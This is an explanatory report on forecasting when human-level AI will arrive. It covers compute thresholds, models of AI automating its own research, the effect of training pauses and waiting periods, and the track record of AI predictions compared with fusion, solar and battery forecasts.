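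Power was a better benchmark, because an engine too heavy for the power it produces cannot lift itself. A forecaster could have used it to rule out dates when every engine was too heavy, but not to predict that powered flight would come in 1903. On 8 December of that year, Samuel Langley's aeroplane, which had an engine of about 52 horsepower, crashed into the Potomac River. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They had spent years learning how to shape a wing and control an aircraft through glider and wind-tunnel tests. As Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, this knowledge reduced the power they needed.

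Fusion also has a natural example, the Sun, but measurements of it are even less useful. The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity, which takes an enormous mass, and each cubic metre of its core produces only a few hundred watts. A fusion reactor has to confine its fuel another way and run at around ten times the core's temperature. Fusion researchers can calculate from physics how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long they must confine it, so they do not need the Sun as a benchmark.

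AI researchers have no equivalent theory, so Cotra used the brain to estimate the threshold. This did not require a new method of forecasting. The rest of her model consists of trends in prices, spending and efficiency, much like those an analyst would use for solar power, and her largest known mistake was in one of those trends.

The estimate spans 17 orders of magnitude, from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all of evolution. Crossing that range would take 31 years at the growth rate Cotra expected and about 17 years at the rate Epoch measured. The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for a mind, but engineers who build one differently may need much more or much less.

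## Technology that speeds its own development, and forecasts that change the outcome

Someone who extends a past growth rate into the future assumes that nothing will change the pace, but with AI, two things could. AI companies use AI in their own research, so each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Investors, governments and AI companies also act on forecasts, which can hasten or delay human-level AI.

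### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Computer engineers use a formula known as Amdahl's law to work out what they gain by speeding up part of a job. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. If AI did half of the research instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so the pace could at most double. If AI did 90% of it instantly, the pace could increase at most tenfold.

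| Share of work automated | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI is very fast, most of the gain comes when it takes over the last few tasks, so a company could automate half its research and see little change. The formula underestimates the gain if researchers can rearrange their work, for instance by running many cheap experiments instead of choosing one carefully. It overestimates the gain if the remaining human work grows, as when engineers have far more code to review.

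### Davidson's model of the loop

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up at one moment, but in AI research the faster work produces better AI, which can then take on more of the work. Tom Davidson added this loop to Cotra's brain-based model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, effective compute grows through spending, better chips and better algorithms. As it grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including research, which adds to the workforce improving chips and algorithms. He gave roughly even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years.

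His model also includes two things that slow progress. Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments need compute, so a company with a million AI systems doing research might still have to wait for chips. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

A simplified example shows how much depends on the second brake. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms, the number of chips is fixed, and experiments take no time or computing power. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit into 16 months. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes six months, and progress slows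 down.

Researchers call the accelerating case a software-only singularity, though nobody has shown that it holds. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Davidson that puts superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) about a year away if this case holds.

### What forecasters expected

In 2025 METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small pilot study of this loop, with eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert put the chance of this threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%.

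The forecasters then supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to manage such projects, though a median of eight people is unreliable. The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. The forecast can still come true, but only if its two-year period begins by the start of 2027.

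LEAP's panel of experts took up the subject at the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (The set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. Earlier models had already solved three between them.)

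### How much AI speeds up research

Evidence from inside AI companies is now fairly plentiful but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This does not mean that progress was eight times as fast, because an AI may use more lines for the same job and coding is only part of research.

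METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected such a gap, and some of the faster work is presumably on tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

An experiment would be better evidence than people's impressions, but it requires developers to do some work without AI, and fewer and fewer are willing to. METR (2026), which found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50 and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

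Faster progress in AI does not prove that AI is speeding its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. People could have invented that technique without help from AI.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to separate these causes and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of a doubled pace depends heavily on the analysis. Different ways of using the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks other factors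 probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

Even the estimate of 1.4 would exceed the forecast of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, Mowshowitz notes, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The loop may also have been strengthening for months before outsiders could see it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

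### Why doubling the pace takes so much

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same two constraints on progress as Davidson to infer that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

Cotra starts from the fact that effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double total growth from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. She allows for a range of two to three times.

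Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra compute, making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

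By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up would mean that AI had taken over at least 90% of researchers' work, even if it did its share instantly. A benchmark trend and some informal reports are weak evidence for so large a change. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast as before, algorithms would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 3.2 times the labour before allowing for the easy ideas running out. This is close to the threefold speed-up that METR's survey respondents reported. The public evidence therefore fits a company whose researchers work three times as fast about as well as one where they work ten times as fast, and most of the evidence that might distinguish the two is redacted.

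Some research may also take longer to automate. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research judgement into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which developers can check and so train AI to do. The other is judging whether a better score reflects a real improvement, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the same rate, the model's forecast for AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is June 2027. If the second skill improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That rate is an assumption, but it illustrates how long a persistent bottleneck could delay such AI, in this case about 20 months, given that everything else keeps accelerating.

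### Computers that design computers

For decades, engineers have designed each generation of computer chips using software that ran on the previous one. In the early 1970s people still drew much of a chip's layout by hand, but a modern chip has billions of transistors, too many to arrange without software.

Despite this loop, chips improved at a steady exponential rate, because better tools and a growing workforce roughly cancelled out the growing difficulty of improving them. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Someone extending Moore's law didn't need to model design software, because its effect was already in the data.

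The past trend in AI progress also includes any help AI gave to AI research. Extending that trend will give dates that are too late only if this help is growing faster than the research is getting harder. METR's findings suggest that this is now happening at one company.

There are reasons to expect AI's loop to be stronger. Chip design software did the calculations, but engineers still chose what to build, and a new chip then needed a factory that took years to construct. AI could in principle make those choices too, so the automated share of the work could approach 100%, where Amdahl's law no longer sets a limit. A better algorithm can also run on chips a company already has. Forecasters therefore have to model the loop for AI, though they could safely leave it out for chips. They have no comparable reason to model one for solar power or fusion, because electricity is only one of many costs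 in making a solar panel, and a fusion plant cannot help with anything until someone builds it.

### Forecasts that people act on

A technology forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. From the early 1990s, American chip companies turned the expectation into a joint roadmap, which later became international. It set out when each generation of chips was due and what equipment it would need. Suppliers worked to those dates, and a company that fell behind could expect its rivals to stay on schedule.

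The forecast was therefore partly self-fulfilling, though nobody can say to what extent, because there was no comparable chip industry that lacked a roadmap. Its influence also had limits, as keeping to the old pace had become very difficult by the time the industry published the last edition of the roadmap in 2016.

Solar power has a similar loop. If a forecast of cheap panels persuades governments and utilities to order more of them, the extra production makes panels cheaper, in line with Wright's law. By contrast, the American fusion plan of 1976 projected a demonstration reactor by 1990 if it received the largest budget it proposed, but Congress never provided that money.

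Forecasts of human-level AI could speed up its development or slow it down. A company that believes its rivals will automate their research in 2027 has a strong reason to spend more now. A government that believes the same may try to stop them, which could make an accurate forecast wrong. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and that the AI Futures Project now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. If governments adopted that plan, the group's early dates would be wrong because people had taken them seriously. There is little evidence that this has happened so far, and Vance's reading of the scenario doesn't show that it changed policy.

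People in a race find it hard to slow down even when they want to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to improve AI more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR was then examining Anthropic and finding that the company had doubled its pace.

### What a six-week delay is worth

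Anthropic has since put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 30 November 2026). The delay was at least six weeks, but *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

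The figure is small because research continues during the delay, using the models the company already has. In an invented example, the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old one, so going without it for 42 days would set research back by about 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. By contrast, if builders stopped work on an almost finished fusion plant for six weeks, it would open about six weeks late.

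Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of both waiting periods, assuming that companies applied them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used that group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its results are not an independent check.

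| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in the first two columns) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

A waiting period can delay the later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. The first model starts helping with development late, so the second is finished late, and the second model's own waiting period then adds to the delay.

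Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, since six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly affecting when dangerous AI arrives. The larger effect may be on what other companies and governments do next, which is much harder to model.

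Estimates like these make forecasts easier to judge. The AI Futures Project's November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Without an estimate of how much delay a slowdown causes, the group could blame any missed date on one, and nobody could tell whether the forecast was wrong, as with the 1990 date for fusion. By the group's own model, Anthropic's six weeks would account for an error of a few days, but not a year.

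### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now also do some of the forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of predictions about future events. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. He still regards the tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than strict tests.

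Their main advantage is how much work they can do. In half an hour, an agent can gather past frequencies, read official documents in several languages and analyse a question, which would take de Neufville a week. This would help with conditional forecasts, which require answers to many versions of the same question, such as what happens if spending falls, if a government imposes a waiting period, or if one kind of research proves hard to automate. Human panels are usually too slow and expensive for that.

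It helps much less with predicting the date of human-level AI. The tournament questions have answers within months, so success on them is weak evidence of skill at forecasting many years ahead. Testing an agent on old long-range questions is also difficult, because a model asked to predict the year 2000 from the evidence of 1964 has been trained on text about what happened. Human forecasters are a poor benchmark for this subject too, since superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts have. And because agents learn from much the same articles, surveys and trend lines that people use, their agreement with human forecasters would add little independent evidence.

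## How forecasts about AI have fared when checked

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Predictions like this gave the field a lasting reputation for optimism, although most forecasts that have come due since 2022 underestimated progress.

### The founders' predictions

Muehlhauser read the famous early predictions in context and concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, thought in 1961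 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime (he died in 2016). In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

Some of these predictions were more modest than they sound. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in work that required flexible movement in rough surroundings, and in some face-to-face services, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI. The most extravagant quotation of the period may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and a colleague complained that the article contained imaginary quotations. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving it as "Ronald".

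### The poll of 1972

People who publish a date for human-level AI are not typical of their field. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon it might arrive, and sceptics may have had less reason than enthusiasts to bring it up. The best evidence of what other researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, reported in Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Asked how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years.

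About three-quarters of the researchers polled therefore expected to wait beyond 1992, when Simon's twenty-year forecast still had eight years to run. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* remarks that these researchers do not seem especially optimistic, considering how early it was. Michie hardly describes the poll's method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He presented the answers only as "samples of subjective opinion", since he saw no objective basis for a prediction.

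The contrast between the poll and the famous quotations suggests that people remember predictions selectively. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives rough guesses for the size of the bias: volunteered predictions are probably less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and predictions from groups inclined to optimism about two decades earlier.

Forecasts of human-level AI almost stopped after the early 1970s. Muehlhauser knows of only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. He thinks the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems. The view that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI therefore rests mainly on forecasts that a handful of people made in one period.

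### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wrote the best-known study of these predictions as a group, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. From a database of 257 predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and assigned each a median year. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, and experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'.

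The claim about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Another column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The 62 predictions with that label matched the number of experts in the paper, and the remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Good were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

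Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predicted dates differ a great deal, though the data is sparse. Many of those dates have not yet arrived, so the difference does not show that the experts were more accurate. The people most committed to building AGI gave the earliest dates, as one would expect if optimism had drawn them to the subject.

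Forecasts still tend to cluster about twenty years ahead, but the pattern is weaker. It resembles the old joke that fusion is always decades away, and Bhabha's forecast of two decades and the 1964 panel's forecast of 22 years would both fit it. A careful forecaster can also keep giving the same distance. Someone who gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median 20 years away, and this is consistent as long as she learns nothing that changes the 3.4%. The cluster may also reflect the habits of a few small groups. In an edited collection of 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

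### Milestones from the 2016 survey

Surveys avoid some of this bias because researchers choose the questions and the respondents in advance. In 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the answers about six and a half years later. He estimated that the respondents had expected about 9 of the milestones by then and judged that AI had reached 10.

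The researchers' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Levermore also rescored the forecasts with different dates. Making every predicted wait 50% longer, as a reader in 2016 who remembered Simon might have done, would have worsened the score to 0.27. Making every wait a third shorter would have worsened it to 0.29.

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, however. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI actually reached, would have scored 0.21 too. The researchers knew roughly how many milestones AI would reach, but they were not much good at choosing which. For example, they gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, and ten years for AI to write good Python code. By 2023 Levermore judged that AI could write the code but not fold the laundry. (His method of rounding probabilities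 down counted against the researchers, and some of his verdicts were subjective.)

Forecasts began to look too cautious at about the time OpenAI released GPT-4, two weeks after Levermore published his review. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected AI to take years to write a good high school history essay, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months. In contests run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress for 2023, and experts underestimated it by more.

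### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists between June and October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe four months of discussion in which the participants had incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's mind much. The tournament was mostly about distant dangers, but 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the level AI actually reached:

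| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four of these surprises depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one forecasting mistake than to four separate ones. A single exam can also exaggerate a surprise. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 olympiad had one exceptionally hard problem and that the rest were easy or medium, at a level AI could already handle. The gold medal therefore reflected better reliability more than any new ability.

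Across all 38 questions, including those unrelated to AI, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters with a special interest in AI have predicted benchmark results more accurately. The website AI Digest asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 respondents with what happened.

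| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
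| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents came within seven points on three of the five benchmarks and were too cautious on the other two. Their revenue forecast was off by almost half. The FrontierMath result slightly overstates how well they predicted. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. That model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, so later respondents had much less of the eventual increase left to predict.

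By Todd's account, the forecasts he and others made from August 2025 onwards fared worse because they were too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. AI scored 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Most panellists expected an 80% time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the total passed $100 billion by July.

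Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misread low scores. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and a comparable rise from 10% would end closer to 20% than to 12%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will predict too little progress until a score reaches about 50%, and may then predict too much, as the AI Digest respondents did for SWE-bench.

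The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2016 the median AI researcher gave even odds that AI would be discovering and proving top theorems in 50 years. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to achieve a feat like solving a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI published its models' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

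### Forecasts that were too fast

Company heads and enthusiasts have often made the opposite mistake. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor judges mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*. During 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". A forecaster who spreads probability over many years can reasonably move the expected date later as time passes, but "for sure" left no probability for any year after 2026.

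Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judges this false in any meaningful sense. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what AI company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

Whether such a forecast looks foolish depends partly on what people compare it with. Taylor also records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published its models' Navier–Stokes solution about nine months after his deadline and about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

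The AI Futures Project has checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*, most systematically. For each measurable prediction, it estimates how fast events have moved relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at 65% in February 2026. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. Software benchmarks were far behind. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

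By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench. The estimate also depends on the aggregation method. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The project considers these figures worse indicators because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute.

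The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. Its largest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns, a mistake the AI Digest respondents also made. It had China merging its leading AI projects under state control by mid-2026, which has not happened. The scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

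### What a good score is worth

People who forecast benchmarks well may still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found the two groups about equally accurate on the questions for 2025. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. This is unsurprising, because two people can agree that a benchmark score will reach 90% next year and disagree about whether that brings AI closer to doing someone's job.

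Todd was too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics and programming, but like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, so AI is clearly useful to many people, but it has not changed the economy in the way that a machine able to do every job presumably would.

The predictions most relevant to AI timelines also take the longest to check. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades the main claims of a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. Three are on track, one is clearly wrong, and the other four are open or too early to grade. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while specialists gave 9%. Nobody can score either forecast yet.

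How the forecasts are selected also affects the results. Taylor admits that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so a collection of quotations will make forecasters look too optimistic. Todd scored questions on which AI had made rapid progress. Forecasts of what AI will fail to do attract less attention, but they can also prove right or wrong. Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted that AI would fall short of a typical ten-year-old at a game like *Pokémon*, but by June an Anthropic model had finished one in about 50 hours of play.

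Even with a fixed list of questions, a forecaster's score depends on which events were chosen and who did the grading. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published about ten forecasts a year since 2018 and graded 69 of them. It counts 33 as hits, or 48%, and 57% with half marks for partial successes. But it deliberately forecasts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and grades its own forecasts. It could have scored much higher by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Many of the events it missed also happened later than predicted. For example, it forecast in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened only after the deadline.

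### Compared with other technologies

Under the 30% rule, long-range technology forecasts succeeded between 14% and 37% of the time. At least five well-known forecasts of human-level AI, or something close to it, have reached their dates, and all five failed: Simon's for 1980, Good's for 1978 and 1994, the Gordon and Helmer panel's for 1990, and Moravec's for 2010. If such forecasts normally succeed 37% of the time, all five would fail by chance about 10% of the time. If the normal rate is 14%, all five would fail nearly half the time. Even the 10% figure overstates the case against AI forecasters, because Good made two of the five forecasts and people remember some of them because they failed.

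Some of the old forecasts have not failed yet. The 1972 respondents who thought human-level AI was 50 years away will count as right if it arrives by 2037, because the rule allows an error of 15 years.

*AI 2027* is close to the borderline. An event can take up to 1.3 times as long as predicted and still pass, so progress must run at 77% of the scenario's pace or faster. The latest range, 70% to 90%, includes that threshold. This would be a respectable result for a technology forecast, but about a year of progress is a much easier test than the decades covered by the studies behind the standard.

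The 2022 tournament offers the fairest comparison because the same people forecast AI and climate technology at the same time. They underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. It is hard to say whether the AI or climate errors were larger because the questions were of different kinds, but the AI forecasts were not clearly worse.

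The 28-year error about mathematics is similar in size to an error about electric truck batteries, which reached the price experts expected for 2050 about 26 years early. Few people outside the energy industry noticed. AI forecasters make their predictions in public, often about questions that are settled within a year or two, and both enthusiasts and critics keep lists of each other's mistakes. This visibility probably explains much of AI forecasting's bad reputation.

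AI forecasters have erred in both directions. They predicted a complete human-level machine much too soon, as fusion researchers did with power stations, and later expected measured progress to be slower than it was, as energy experts did with batteries. Extending today's rapid progress to the date of human-level AI requires both kinds of judgement, and the record does not show whether the resulting date should be moved earlier or later.

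## Arguments that a mind cannot be forecast like a machine

Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued, mostly before today's AI existed, that a good forecast of human-level AI is impossible in principle. Past mistakes in forecasting it don't show this. If one of their arguments holds for a machine mind but not for a fusion plant, forecasters of AI may need a different method. An argument that holds for both is about inventions in general.

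### A machine without a parts list

According to the argument from missing theory, nobody can say when a machine will be intelligent because there is no accepted theory of intelligence. To say when a project will finish, a forecaster has to know roughly how much work is left, and for that she needs a theory of the finished product. An engineer planning a fusion plant can list what she still lacks, such as walls that will survive years of neutron bombardment and a reliable supply of tritium fuel, but nobody can write such a list for a mind.

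The argument's weak point is its claim that a forecaster needs a theory, because people often build things before they understand them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. Language models are a closer example. Their developers train one large network to predict text, rather than building grammar, memory and reasoning as separate parts, and the network picks up abilities that nobody designed individually.

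Some of this progress has been very predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured a language model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When they increased the size of the model and the amount of data along with the compute, the loss *L* fell as a power of the compute *C*:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. OpenAI used this kind of curve to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

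However, nobody hires a worker for a low loss. Suppose a job has ten steps and the AI must get all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Steady improvement on the steps of a job can look like almost no progress followed by a leap if only completed jobs are counted. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparently sudden abilities of language models were leaps of this sort, produced by the way researchers scored the tests. But a forecaster can anticipate such a leap only if she knows what the steps are, and for most human jobs she doesn't. The lack of a theory is a smaller problem than the argument implies, because developers can build AI and predict some of its progress without one. But they still can't calculate how much progress human-level AI would require.

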